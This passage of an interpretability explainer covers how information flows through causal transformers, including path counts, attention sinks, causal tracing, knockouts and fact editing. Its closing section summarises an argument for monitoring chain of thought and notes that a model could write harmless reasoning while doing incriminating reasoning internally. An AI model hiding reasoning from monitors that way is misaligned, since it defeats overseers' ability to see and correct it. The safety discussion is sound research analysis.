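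Ferrando and Voita's more basic reply is that removing a component is an imperfect test of whether it contributed. Later components sometimes compensate for the loss, so the output may hardly change even though the component contributed in the original run. This is a fair defence of the routes as a description of what the model did, but it does not help someone who wants to know which edges the output depends on.

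Kervadec and colleagues accept that an edge's size doesn't guarantee a causal effect, but they defend using size on practical grounds. Patching needs a contrasting prompt, and ordinary text has no obvious one. Patching millions of edges in a model with 14 billion parameters, for thousands of texts, would also take too much computation. They did test whole traces by removing the other edges. For OLMo 13B on a single GPU, they estimate that finding the traces for all 5,000 texts takes about six days and testing them takes 66 days.

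Scores based on vectors also do well at ranking input tokens. Chen and colleagues blanked out the tokens of 300 sentences one by one, once from most to least important and once in reverse, and compared how the prediction's probability fell in the two orders. Information flow routes scored 0.084, their own method scored 0.085, and a random ranking scored −0.001.

Yu and Xia (2026), in *Harmonic Circuit*, combined the two approaches, using information flow scores to choose edges and removal to test them. They studied two models that write music as text, on 963 folk-tune passages in which the next chord should return to the home key. For each passage, a greedy search selected fewer than 6% of the edges between different tokens. When these were removed, the models lost most of their ability to name the right chord, while removing the same number of random edges changed almost nothing. As in Manvi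 and Tajreen's work, the random edges were not required to carry as much attention as the selected ones. Yu and Xia also removed equal numbers of edges of different kinds from the selected set. Removing edges between the tokens of a single chord symbol did far more damage than removing any other kind, though these edges made up a small part of the set.

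## Why the shape of the grid favours some positions

In a causal grid, every edge leads to the same position or a later one, so early tokens have more paths to the prediction than late ones. With three tokens and two layers, the first token has three paths to the last cell, the second has two and the third has one. With 100 tokens and 32 layers, the first token has almost 10³⁰ paths to the last cell, while the last token has only one.

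Early tokens keep this advantage even when every position divides its attention equally. Take the three-token rollout example again, but without residual edges. The third position gives each token a weight of 1/3, the second gives 1/2 to the first token and 1/2 to itself, and the first can read only itself. After two layers, the tokens have these shares of the last cell:

- First token: 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 11/18
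- Second token: 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/18
- Third token: 1/3 × 1/3 = 2/18

The first token gains even though no position gives early tokens more weight than late ones, because it also reaches the last cell through the second and third positions. If we trace the weights down from the last cell, each step either stays at the same position or moves to an earlier one, and a step at the first position can only stay there. After ten layers, the first token's share is 99.8%.

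### Over-squashing

When information from many tokens has to fit into one vector, some of it may be lost. Researchers call this over-squashing in graph neural networks, where each node repeatedly updates its vector from its neighbours' vectors. Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, explains that if each node has k neighbours, a node's vector depends on k nodes after one layer and about k² after two, but stays the same size. Over-squashing can also happen over short distances when only a few edges connect two dense parts of a graph, because everything that passes between the parts has to go through those edges.

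The standard measure is sensitivity, or how much a node's vector changes when one input changes slightly. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, derived a limit on it for causal transformers. If y is the final vector at the last position and xᵢ is the embedding of token i, then

‖∂y/∂xᵢ‖ ≤ C × (sum, over all paths from token i, of the product of the edge weights),

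where C is a constant. The weight of an edge is its attention weight divided by a constant that stands for layer normalisation. If the path stays at the same position, the residual edge adds 1. The derivation treats attention weights as independent of the input, as the similar bound by Lee and Clark does.

Barbero and colleagues conclude that early tokens have more opportunity to preserve their information because they have more paths. However, which token has the advantage also depends on depth. In the three-token example, with the normalisation constant set to 1, the path sums after two layers are 1.28 for the first token, 0.94 for the second and 1.78 for the third. The last token has the highest sum despite having only one path, because the residual edges strengthen every step of that path. A third layer changes the sums to 3.62, 2.01 and 2.37, which puts the first token ahead. These sums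 are only upper limits on how strongly the prediction responds to each token, so a token with a high sum may still have little effect.

### Copying and counting

Barbero and colleagues looked for signs of this loss in Gemini 1.5, then a leading Google model. They asked it for the last digit of a string of ones that ended in a zero. By about 300 digits, it started to answer "one". It did much better when the zero came first and they asked for the first digit. Hinting that the answer might not be a one also helped a lot, as did replacing the run of ones with alternating ones and zeros. In counting tests, errors grew quickly with length, and the most common answer was 100, so the model was probably estimating rather than counting.

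The bound is consistent with the first digit's advantage. But the hint contained no information about the string, so the model could evidently still find the zero when prompted to look for it. The wrong answers therefore do not show that information about the zero had been lost.

Dilution is another possible cause, because adding a one to a string of 300 ones hardly changes an average over the string. Barbero and colleagues proved that, as a string grows, its final vector becomes arbitrarily close to that of the same string with its last token repeated, provided that positional information fades with distance. They call this representational collapse. In Gemma 7B, the difference between the vectors was close to the limit of numerical precision when a string of one repeated digit reached about 50 digits. Adding a comma after every third digit kept the vectors apart.

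Models from 2026 copy random text almost perfectly but still have trouble with repetition. In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 strings of 30 to 3,000 letters. On long runs of one letter, the models sometimes wrote far too many letters or stopped early. With its reasoning turned off, Qwen3.5 returned nothing 112 times, but never on a random string. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated a short block up to a length of 1,000 and then changed some characters at random. The models copied the string less accurately when more of the repetitions remained exact. Newer models have since replaced those in both studies. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) reports a mismatch between the internal vectors of five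 open models and the answers they give when counting.

Wen and colleagues suggest that models find their place partly by matching the last few characters against the original, which fails when the same characters occur in many places. Guo and colleagues identify a related weakness in how models represent position. The usual positional encodings change only the attention weights. In a run of identical tokens, the values start out identical too, so moving weight from one to another changes nothing. They built a model that also rotates the values by an angle that depends on distance, so the vector a position reads carries information about how far away its source is. They then trained small models to copy strings of up to 2,000 letters and tested them near that limit:

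| Positional encoding | Layers | Random letters | Runs of about 100 letters | One letter throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 75% | 0% | 5% |
| ALiBi (penalty for distance) | 6 | 99.7% | 93% | 12% |
| RoPE (rotated queries and keys) | 6 | 97% | 81% | 26% |
| Rotated values | 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The model with rotated values has the same causal mask as the others and fewer layers. Its perfect scores show that the shape of the grid does not prevent exact copying, even of a single repeated letter.

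### Collapse onto the first token

The first token's share in the opening example reached 99.8% after ten layers. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that this happens in any sufficiently deep model made only of causal attention layers, provided that its weight matrices stay within certain limits. As the number of layers grows, the first token's share of every cell approaches 1. The share of any later token j is at most

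C(1 − (j − 1)ε)ᵗ,

where t is the number of layers after the first, C is a constant and ε is a small positive number.

The proof relies on softmax never giving an attention weight of exactly zero. Suppose every attention weight allowed by the causal mask is at least ε. In each layer, the total weight at positions j and later loses at least a fraction (j − 1)ε to the j − 1 positions before j. The mask prevents this weight from returning, so the loss compounds with every layer.

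The same argument applies to other masks. With a sliding window, the weight still collapses onto the first token, though more slowly. If all tokens can read a prefix of several tokens, the weight collapses onto the whole prefix, and each token in it keeps a share. Wu and colleagues connect this to earlier observations that models give these tokens unusually heavy attention.

Many models counteract the drift by favouring nearby tokens. ALiBi, for example, subtracts a penalty m from the attention score for each position of distance. Within one layer, attention then falls exponentially with distance. Across layers, however, the number of paths grows with distance, and the share of a token x positions back is, up to constant factors, of the order of

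C(t + x, x) · e^(−mx).

Here C(t + x, x) is the path count for t + 1 layers. The product peaks at about x = t/(eᵐ − 1). With m = 0.5, the peak is about 11 positions back after 8 layers and 48 positions back after 32. A stronger penalty moves the peak towards the end of the text, and more layers move it towards the start.

### Why trained models do not collapse

Trained models show no such collapse, even with dozens of layers. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) attribute this to residual edges, which the theorem leaves out. As in rollout, they describe each layer as a mixture of attention and a plain copy:

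R = (1 − λ)I + λA,

where A holds the attention weights and λ is the share that attention contributes. The theorem corresponds to λ = 1, and Abnar and Zuidema's rollout sets λ to 1/2 in every layer. Herasimchyk and colleagues instead measured λ in each layer. If x is the residual copy and u is the attention output, both taken over all positions together, then

λ = (‖x + u‖ + ‖u‖ − ‖x‖) / (2‖x + u‖).

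λ is attention's Shapley value as a share of the total length. The Shapley value is the average of the length attention adds on its own and the length it adds to the residual copy. If the residual copy x has length 10 and attention's output u has length 1 and is at right angles to x, λ is only about 0.05.

Small changes in λ matter because they accumulate over layers. With uniform attention over three tokens, the first, second and third tokens have these shares of the last cell:

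| λ | After 2 layers | After 12 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61, 0.28, 0.11 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.32, 0.24, 0.44 | 0.94, 0.05, 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.07, 0.06, 0.87 | 0.36, 0.21, 0.44 |

The twelve-layer model still gives most weight to its first and last tokens at λ = 0.1, but it has nearly collapsed at λ = 0.5.

Herasimchyk and colleagues proved that the causal mask shifts influence towards earlier tokens with every layer, while stronger residual edges (a smaller λ) and positional encodings that favour nearby tokens shift it towards later ones. The proofs assume that a later position's attention is never weighted more towards the start of the text than an earlier position's. The averaged attention in the models they tested very nearly met this condition.

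An infinitely deep model collapses onto the first token if the sum of λ, attention's share at each layer, is infinite. If the sum is finite, every position keeps some influence over its own final vector. Any constant positive λ, such as 1/2, gives an infinite sum. So do the values 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, although they shrink towards zero. The values 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on prevent collapse because they add up to only about 1.64. Residual edges therefore only delay collapse unless attention's share shrinks fast enough with depth. The theorem can't be used to check whether this happens in a real model, because a real model has a finite number of layers and so always has a finite sum.

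For real models, comparing rollout with measured influence gives more useful evidence. Herasimchyk and colleagues did this for ten models, with 3 to 176 billion parameters, on three collections of text, making 30 settings. They measured how strongly the probability of the predicted token responded to small changes in each of 256 embeddings, then averaged the results over many texts. They compared this profile with the rollout shares using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance influence would have to move to turn one profile into the other, here as a fraction of the text's length.

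The mean distance was 0.62 for rollout with attention alone, 0.60 with λ fixed at 1/2, and 0.09 with the measured values. In a text of 256 tokens, this is an average error of about 158 positions with attention alone and 23 with the measured values.

The models that use ALiBi provide the best evidence for an architectural cause. Herasimchyk and colleagues removed all effects of the text from these models' attention weights, leaving only the mask and the distance penalty. Combined with the measured values of λ, this was enough to bring the distances down to between 0.02 and 0.19. The same simplification does not work for RoPE, because RoPE encodes position by rotating queries and keys that depend on the text. For RoPE models, they averaged the contributions of the actual value vectors, so the fit partly depends on what the models had learned. Training also affects λ in both groups, because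 it determines how long the vectors are.

The result held when they measured influence by blanking out tokens instead, with a mean distance of 0.10 compared with 0.64 and 0.63 for the other rollouts. When they multiplied the attention outputs of six models by 0.8 or 1.2, the theory correctly predicted in all 24 comparisons whether influence at each end of the text would rise or fall. On texts of 2,048 tokens, the measured values still gave the best match for every model, but by varying margins. The distance for Qwen2.5 7B was 0.05, compared with 0.55 for a fixed λ of 1/2, while the distances for BLOOM 7B were 0.14 and 0.15.

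### Heavy attention to the first token

Trained models direct a great deal of attention to the first token, although influence within them does not collapse onto it. On a typical prompt, almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B goes to the marker that opens the text. Researchers call a token that attracts so much attention without an obvious reason an attention sink. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue that the sink prevents the layers from mixing the tokens' information too thoroughly.

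The weights in an attention head have to sum to 1, even when no token is useful to it. The head can still add almost nothing to the residual stream by putting nearly all its weight on a token with a very short value vector. One head in Gemma 7B attends to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the opening marker, whose value vector is the shortest of those available to the head. The causal mask also makes the marker a safe target, because every position can attend to it but it can't take in information from the rest of the text.

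To test the idea, Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, for example from "greatest" to "best", and tracked how the vectors at other positions changed. The effect spread much further when they removed the opening marker. They also trained models with 120 million parameters on the same amount of text but with different context lengths. Models trained with a context of 128 tokens developed essentially no sinks, while those trained with longer contexts developed many. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that on average gave more than 80% of their attention to the first token rose with model size, from 46% in the 8B model to 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model.

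These trends match the prediction that deeper models and longer contexts need a stronger brake. The Gemma test is harder to interpret, because removing the marker can break a model. Barbero and colleagues trained a small model with the marker always in first place, and its prediction loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56 when they removed the marker. The wider spread in Gemma may partly reflect a similar breakdown.

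Their training runs also help separate the effect of the mask from the effect of learning. The small models had no sinks at the start of training. A model trained without a fixed opening marker still developed a sink at whichever token came first. This means that models learn the sink during training, and the mask makes the first position the natural place for it.

### Lost in the middle

Language models often retrieve information better from the start or end of a long text than from the middle, an effect known as "lost in the middle". Herasimchyk and colleagues measured influence profiles that are often U-shaped too, but these profiles show responses to small changes, not success at retrieval. They leave the connection between influence and retrieval for later work.

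*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) argues that the U-shape exists before training. In this analysis, an untrained model spreads its attention evenly, the causal mask favours the start of the text, and the residual edges preserve the last token. However, *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (Huan and Yuan, 2026) shows that neither the mask nor the residual edges alone force a U-shape.

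Even together, they do not guarantee a U-shape. Herasimchyk and colleagues give an example with three tokens in which the third position attends mainly to the second, and the second attends mainly to itself. At one level of mixing, the middle token has 84% of the influence, the first has 2% and the last has 14%. The architecture allows this pattern, so a U-shape at the start of training could disappear as a model learns which positions to attend to.

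Training can also create a U-shaped bias towards the start and end of the input. Wu and colleagues trained small attention networks on lists of eight items and their labels, followed by a query that matched one of the items. They measured position bias by testing whether accuracy changed when the right answer moved. When the answer was equally likely to be at any position during training, deeper networks favoured earlier positions more strongly. The U-shape appeared only when the answer was always at the start or the end in training and the network had a positional encoding. Without a positional encoding, a causal network learned the bias towards the start but not the one towards the end.

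These results do not necessarily contradict Chowdhury's, because one study calculates influence and the other measures accuracy. They suggest that the bias towards the start has more to do with the mask, and the bias towards the end more to do with learning. The 2024 work on over-squashing reached a similar view, noting that nearby words are usually the most useful for predicting the next one, so a model can predict better by learning to favour them.

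Lee and Clark blame the loss in the middle partly on indirect paths. They call the set of indirect paths between two tokens a "runway", and the build-up of redundant information along them a "runway cascade". Tokens in the middle lie on the runways of many other pairs, so their own information may become less distinct.

Lee and Clark's remedy for this bias reduces each position's attention to tokens that resemble the one just before it, without changing the causal mask or the edges. They tested it on 450-million-parameter models trained on texts of 1,024 tokens, by hiding a five-digit number in a longer text. At 1,280 tokens, the modified model found the number more than 60% of the time and the standard model less than 20%. At 1,216 tokens, the standard model's accuracy was U-shaped across positions, while the modified model's was not. A large part of the bias therefore depends on how a model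 weights its edges, at least when the text is longer than those it was trained on. Within the training length, the modification lowered language-modelling loss by only about 0.02. It also slowed training by 31%.

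## Testing edges and cells by intervention

Attention weights and edge scores come from a normal run of the model, so they cannot show whether the prediction would have been the same without a given edge. To find out, researchers change a cell or an edge, which they call an intervention, then let the model compute everything that follows and record how the output changes.

In the invented "Fido is a" example, suppose the score for "dog" is the second number of the final vector, 2.87. We can remove an attention edge by deleting the vector it carries and leaving the other attention weights unchanged, or by blocking the edge before the softmax, which redistributes its weight among the remaining edges.

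| Edge into "a" | Attention weight | Score after deleting its vector | Score after blocking it before the softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| From "Fido" | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| From "is" | 0.09 | 2.78 | 3.11 |
| From "a" | 0.24 | 3.11 | 4.40 |

The score rises without the edge from "a" to itself, even though that edge has a larger weight than the edge from "is". Removing the edge from "is" can raise or lower the score, depending on the method. Deleting its vector lowers the score slightly, while blocking the edge raises the score because most of its weight moves to "Fido".

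### Three interventions on one prompt

The prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of" has nine tokens, and the first four ("The", "Space", "Need" and "le") name the subject. To patch a cell, Meng and colleagues use a procedure they call causal tracing:

1. Run the prompt and save the vector in every cell.
2. Add random noise to the subject's embeddings and run the prompt again.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but put the saved vector back into one cell and let the model compute the rest.

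*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives the probability of "Seattle" for this prompt as 0.923 in the normal run and 0.001 with noise. The total effect of the noise is the difference, 0.922. If restoring one vector raised the probability to 0.301, the indirect effect of that cell would be 0.300.

A restored vector affects the prediction through every path that leaves its cell. To patch only some of these paths, researchers hold the others at their noisy values. For example, they can restore the vector at "le" after layer 10 and fix the outputs of all higher MLPs at "le" at their noisy-run values. The restored vector then affects the prediction only through paths that avoid those MLPs. To patch a single attention edge, they let the last position read the clean key and value from "le" at one layer, while every other position still reads the noisy ones.

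Knocking out edges doesn't require copying activations from a second run. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) set the attention scores between chosen positions to minus infinity in every head of a few neighbouring layers. The softmax turns these scores into weights of exactly zero. If this stops the last position from attending to the four subject tokens, the drop in the probability of "Seattle" shows how much the prediction relied on that direct attention in those layers.

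Restoring a clean vector tests whether one cell is enough to recover the answer, while a knockout tests whether the model needs an edge to produce it. The results can differ when the same information can take several routes, because restoring one route may recover the answer even though removing it would change little.

### From single patches to a heat map

Repeating the third step of causal tracing for every cell gives one indirect effect per token and layer, which can be shown as a heat map by colouring the grid. The nine-token prompt and the 48 layers of GPT-2 XL require 9 × 48 = 432 patched runs. Meng and colleagues repeated the process with ten samples of noise, for a total of 4,320 runs.

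Parts of the map follow from the shape of the grid. In the top layer, only the cell at the last position can have an effect, because no path leads from the others to the prediction. Restoring that last cell always brings back the original answer in full. At the bottom, restoring the embedding of "is" or "city" does nothing, because the noise never changed it. Between the top and bottom layers, the pattern depends on what the model has learned.

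### Tracing facts in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL could complete correctly. The noise was three times as large as the normal spread of the embeddings, and it lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Outside the cells near the prediction itself, restoring a single cell helped most at the last token of the subject, around layer 15. The average gain there was 8.7 percentage points according to the paper's main text, but its appendix implies about 6.5. Restoring one cell therefore recovered between a third and a half of the lost probability.

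To separate the effects of the MLPs and attention, they restored the outputs of only one kind of block. They did this for ten layers at a time, because restoring a single block had almost no effect. At the last subject token, the gain peaked at 6.6 points for the MLPs and 1.6 for attention. At the last token of the prompt, attention mattered more.

Meng and colleagues then patched paths by holding the MLP outputs at the last subject token to their noisy values. Restoring a cell in the lowest layers no longer helped, but restoring one in higher layers still did. Fixing the attention outputs instead produced no such change. They proposed that MLPs in the middle layers look up facts about the subject, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the last position.

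One objection is that the altered states may be unlike any that occur in normal use. The noisy embeddings belong to no real token, and ordinary text never produces one clean vector surrounded by noisy ones. Meng and colleagues could still trace facts when they matched the noise to the distribution of real embeddings, and their results hardly changed when they also added noise to words after the subject. But when the noise was only as large as the embeddings' normal spread, predictions changed too little for tracing to work, so the method depends on a large disturbance.

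### Repeating the test on newer models

The 2022 paper found a similar pattern in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, which have 6 and 20 billion parameters. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the tracing on 17 models with up to 14 billion parameters, using 100 facts. In GPT and LLaMA models, restoring early MLP outputs at the last subject token generally had a large effect. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, restoring early attention outputs also had a large effect.

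Their other tests gave conflicting results about how much this attention mattered. In one, they restored a clean vector but set a single block back to its noisy output, choosing the layers where the effects were most concentrated. The table shows how much of the indirect effect this removed.

| Model | Attention returned to noisy output | MLP returned to noisy output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
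| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0% | 84% |

Choe and colleagues suggest that information can get around a blocked attention layer. They put more trust in another test, which set the outputs of one kind of block to zero in five consecutive layers. It again pointed to early attention in most Qwen models, but also in LLaMA 3.2 3B, so the models do not divide strictly by family. This test also used a different measure, the share of the model's top 50 tokens that were related to the subject, so either the stronger intervention or the new measure could explain the different result.

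The 84% in the table suggests that MLPs matter in Qwen as well, and a later study, *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), supports this. It traced four models, including some that fill in masked tokens instead of generating text from left to right. In all four, the main early effect came from MLPs at the last subject token. Qwen and Dream, a diffusion model initialized from Qwen's weights, also showed a smaller effect from early attention. In Qwen, early attention probably adds to the role of the MLPs rather than replacing it.

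### The choice of contrasting prompt

Researchers can avoid noise by copying vectors from a second real prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". These vectors are closer to those the model normally produces, but swapping them reveals only what distinguishes the Space Needle from the Eiffel Tower and misses whatever the model needs for both. For example, a vector that only marks the subject as a landmark is much the same in both prompts, so swapping it has little effect, whereas noise would destroy that information.

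The "01" and "00" prompts that Ferrando and Voita compared differ in how much they preserve the need to compare years. To continue "from the year 1701 to the year 17", a model still has to choose a number above 01, so a patch from this prompt changes the year but keeps the need to compare. With "00", almost any ending would fit, so the patch also removes most of that need. Patching from the two prompts can therefore give different results without either being wrong, but a claim that patching has found "the" heads for a task is incomplete unless it includes which prompts were contrasted.

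### The order of steps in recalling a fact

Geva and colleagues used knockouts to find out at which layers information reaches the last position. They tested 1,209 queries in GPT-2 XL and 1,199 in GPT-J, all of which the models answered correctly. In "Beats Music is owned by", for example, the subject is "Beats Music", the other words express the relation, and the answer is "Apple". They blocked attention from the last position to either the subject or the relation across a window of nine layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, and repeated this with the window at every depth in the model.

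Blocking the flow of information from the subject to the last position reduced the answer's probability by up to 60%, and blocking the flow from the relation reduced it by 35% to 45% at the peak. Blocking the relation had its effect in lower layers, so information from the relation reaches the last position before information from the subject does.

In further tests, the last position could read only one of the subject's tokens. The prediction usually stayed the same if this was the subject's last token, but otherwise its probability typically fell by 50% to 100%. By the time the last position reads from the last subject token, the vector there encodes many words associated with the subject. Zeroing ten early MLP outputs at that token removed about 88% of these associations, while zeroing attention outputs instead removed less than 30%. In 68.2% of queries, the attention output at the last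 position already had the right answer as its top word in at least one layer. Blocking the last position from reading the subject cut this to 30.2%.

These results suggest that MLPs first add facts to the subject's vector, then the relation reaches the last position, and then attention extracts the fact that matches the relation. This agrees with the causal tracing results about the early MLPs, but Geva and colleagues also found some of the mappings from subject to answer in the attention heads' weights.

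Knockouts can mislead because information may already have crossed between two positions in a layer below the blocked ones. Geva and colleagues therefore block several layers at once. In GPT-2 XL, blocking the relation in a single layer had no noticeable effect, and blocking more layers at once caused larger drops, so the size of a drop depends partly on how many layers are blocked.

Another problem is that blocking the first token hurts the prediction whatever word it is, probably because it serves as an attention sink. When Geva and colleagues left the first token unblocked, the largest drop from blocking the subject shrank from 60% to 40%. In GPT-J, blocking the relation in layers 5 to 20 then reduced the probability by less than 5% instead of about 20%. The peaks stayed in the same order, so the evidence is better for the sequence of steps than for their relative importance.

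### Images and sound

Models that answer questions about images turn each image into a series of vectors and place them before the text, so the same grid covers both. In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024) applied knockouts to four LLaVA models. They used six types of question, averaging 920 image-question pairs per type, and analysed only questions that the models answered correctly.

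In the 40-layer LLaVA-1.5-13B, researchers first blocked attention from the question's tokens to the image tokens, in windows of nine layers. The probability of the right answer fell in two separate ranges of layers, by about 60% on average around layers 0 to 4 and again around layer 10. The second drop was about 21% for four of the question types and smaller for the other two, which required comparing objects or checking whether they were present.

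To see what moved at each stage, Zhang and colleagues separated the image patches containing the objects in the question from the rest. Blocking the patches without these objects caused most of the first drop, and blocking those with them caused most of the second. They concluded that the question's tokens first receive general information about the whole image and then details about the relevant objects. In the middle layers, the last position reads this information from the question's tokens. Blocking this step reduced the probability by up to about 30% for one question type, whereas stopping the last position from reading the image directly made almost no difference.

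Finally, they applied the unembedding matrix to the last position at every layer. The right answer appeared in lower case around the middle of the stack, with a probability of about 20% to 70% depending on the question type. The capitalised form that the model outputs replaced it only in later layers.

The order of these stages was the same in all four models. The label "general information" is less certain, because the experiment shows which patches mattered but not what their vectors contained. There may also be far more patches without the objects, so blocking them could do more damage simply because it removes more edges. The second stage fits other evidence that LLaVA models can identify a pictured object only from the middle layers on.

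Work from 2026 extends the method to sound and video. In Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, *From Senses to Decisions* (2026) found large drops when attention from the question to the audio and video was blocked in the middle layers, and almost none when only attention from the last position was blocked. The route through the question therefore exists outside the LLaVA family. *From Vision to Language* (2026) applies the same kind of knockout to two video-language models.

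A knockout can also improve an answer. *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (2026) reports that models recovered some of their understanding of sound when they could not attend to the visual tokens in deep layers, so the visual information had evidently been interfering with their processing of sound. The gain was smaller in MiniCPM-o 2.6, possibly because information crossed between sound and vision over more layers than the nine-layer window covered.

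### Connections in long prompts

Testing every pair of positions in a long prompt takes a lot of compute. A text of 600 tokens has 179,700 pairs, and each needs a separate run. Researchers can run fewer tests by searching back from the last token, as the edge-scoring methods do. They can also block attention between whole groups of tokens, such as sentences or lines of code.

Testing tokens in groups can reveal connections that are missed when tokens are tested one at a time. In one 2023 test, Pythia 2.8B had to complete a function call at the end of a Python program of more than 500 tokens. To choose the right variable, it needed information from the definitions of the function and the variable. Most connections between single tokens had little effect on its choice, probably because the other tokens in a definition carried much of the same information. When researchers grouped the tokens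 by line, they found strong connections from the relevant definitions to the function call. The test used only one prompt, and one of the strongest connections came from the definition of an unrelated function.

Some unexpected connections probably look important because the intervention damages the model. On an indirect object identification (IOI) prompt in GPT-2 small, setting attention weights to zero made the connection from "When" to "and" look important, although it has no known role in the task. The connection no longer looked important when researchers instead replaced the information it carried with what it would have carried on a prompt with different names.

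### When other layers do the work

Researchers have seen other parts of a model compensate for a knockout, as Ferrando and Voita warned. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) describes earlier work on IOI that found "backup heads", which take over only when the main heads are disrupted. Other researchers found the same kind of self-repair more widely and named it the hydra effect.

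Hochman and colleagues looked for backups in factual recall in two models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, using 2,000 prompts for each, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They first found the earliest layer after which they could freeze the vectors at the subject's tokens without changing the answer. On average, this was layer 4.6 in LLaMA and layer 8.0 in Qwen.

Next, they searched for a small set of layers that was enough to produce the answer. They passed the subject's vectors only through the chosen layers, and filled the skipped layers with vectors from a prompt about someone else, such as Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", the chosen layers were enough. The sets averaged 5.9 layers in LLaMA and 8.0 in Qwen, counting the embedding as a layer.

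When the search could continue to the top of the stack, it found a different set of layers for 80.1% of the facts in LLaMA and 82.7% in Qwen. These alternatives were longer, averaging 9.5 and 10.5 layers, and ended higher, at layers 13.9 and 18.1 on average. Layers that the model does not normally need for a fact can therefore often produce it when the usual ones cannot. The search extends its path greedily and tries only two upper limits, so it probably misses many more alternatives.

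It is unknown whether the models use these backups in normal runs. The backups' location also depends on the intervention. When Hochman and colleagues filled the skipped layers with frozen copies of the subject's own vectors instead of vectors for another person, the backups ended at layer 17.7 in LLaMA and layer 20.9 in Qwen, but the number of layers in them changed much less. The estimate of how much processing a fact needs is therefore more robust than the estimate of where that processing happens.

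### Finding a fact and editing it

Meng and colleagues tested their account of factual recall by changing the model's weights. Their method, ROME, treats the second matrix of an MLP as a memory that returns a stored vector when given a vector for the subject. ROME changes the matrix so that it returns a vector leading to "Paris" when given the vector for "Space Needle", while disturbing other stored associations as little as possible. They used the average causal tracing results to choose which layer to edit, and the edits worked well.

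Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing identifies the best layer to edit. For 652 facts in GPT-J, they compared the tracing effect at a layer with the success of a ROME edit at the same layer. They measured success as the rise in the new answer's probability divided by the largest possible rise. At layer 6, the default for ROME, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

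ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last, so there was little variation between layers for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. Tracing therefore had much more room to help, but it added at most 3.2 percentage points to the variation explained.

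Their explanation is that many layers could store a given fact, and an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. On this view, tracing can correctly locate a fact without showing where an edit will work. Hochman and colleagues offer a related explanation, which they did not test by editing the models. If a fact takes several steps to compute, an edit can succeed at any step the model has to pass through, even if the knowledge is stored elsewhere.

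The mismatch is more in the layers of the heat map than in its tokens. Tracing pointed to the last token of the subject, and ROME does work better on average there than at other tokens.

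## The longest path and reasoning that is not written down

A longer text gives a transformer more paths to the prediction, but it doesn't make any of them longer. The horizontal links in the wire drawing can make it look as if a model could think for longer within one layer as the text grows. One commenter in an online discussion argued this, then withdrew the claim after another had pointed to the standard pseudocode for a transformer, where the main loop runs once per layer however many tokens there are.

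Every attention edge also goes up a layer, so a path from an embedding to the top of a 32-layer model has exactly 32 edges, however long the text is. Generating text gets around this limit because each sampled token is fed back in at the bottom of the grid. When a 32-layer model writes 1,000 tokens, the longest chain of computation runs through 32,000 layers, with a sampled token after every 32.

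### An argument for reading the chain of thought

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, based a safety argument on this limit:

1. Without sampled tokens, a chain of dependent steps can be only as long as the layers allow. If a task needs a longer chain, some intermediate results have to pass through the text that the model writes before its answer, its chain of thought.
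2. By default, people can understand that text.
3. Someone who monitors the chain of thought can therefore see some of the reasoning behind such tasks.

The first step follows from the shape of the grid, but it covers only tasks that need many steps in sequence. A model could check a thousand unrelated options in parallel, even though that is a lot of work. Some tasks do seem to need long sequences of steps, and there are good theoretical reasons to think so. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, cite a standard form of planning under uncertainty. Ordinary computers can solve it efficiently, but if widely believed conjectures hold, no computation with very few sequential steps can.

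The second step depends on training, since nothing in the grid forces a token to mean to the model what it means to a human reader. The third step is weaker than it may look because, as Korbak and colleagues point out, only some of the reasoning has to appear in the text, so a model could write down the harmless parts and do the incriminating part internally.

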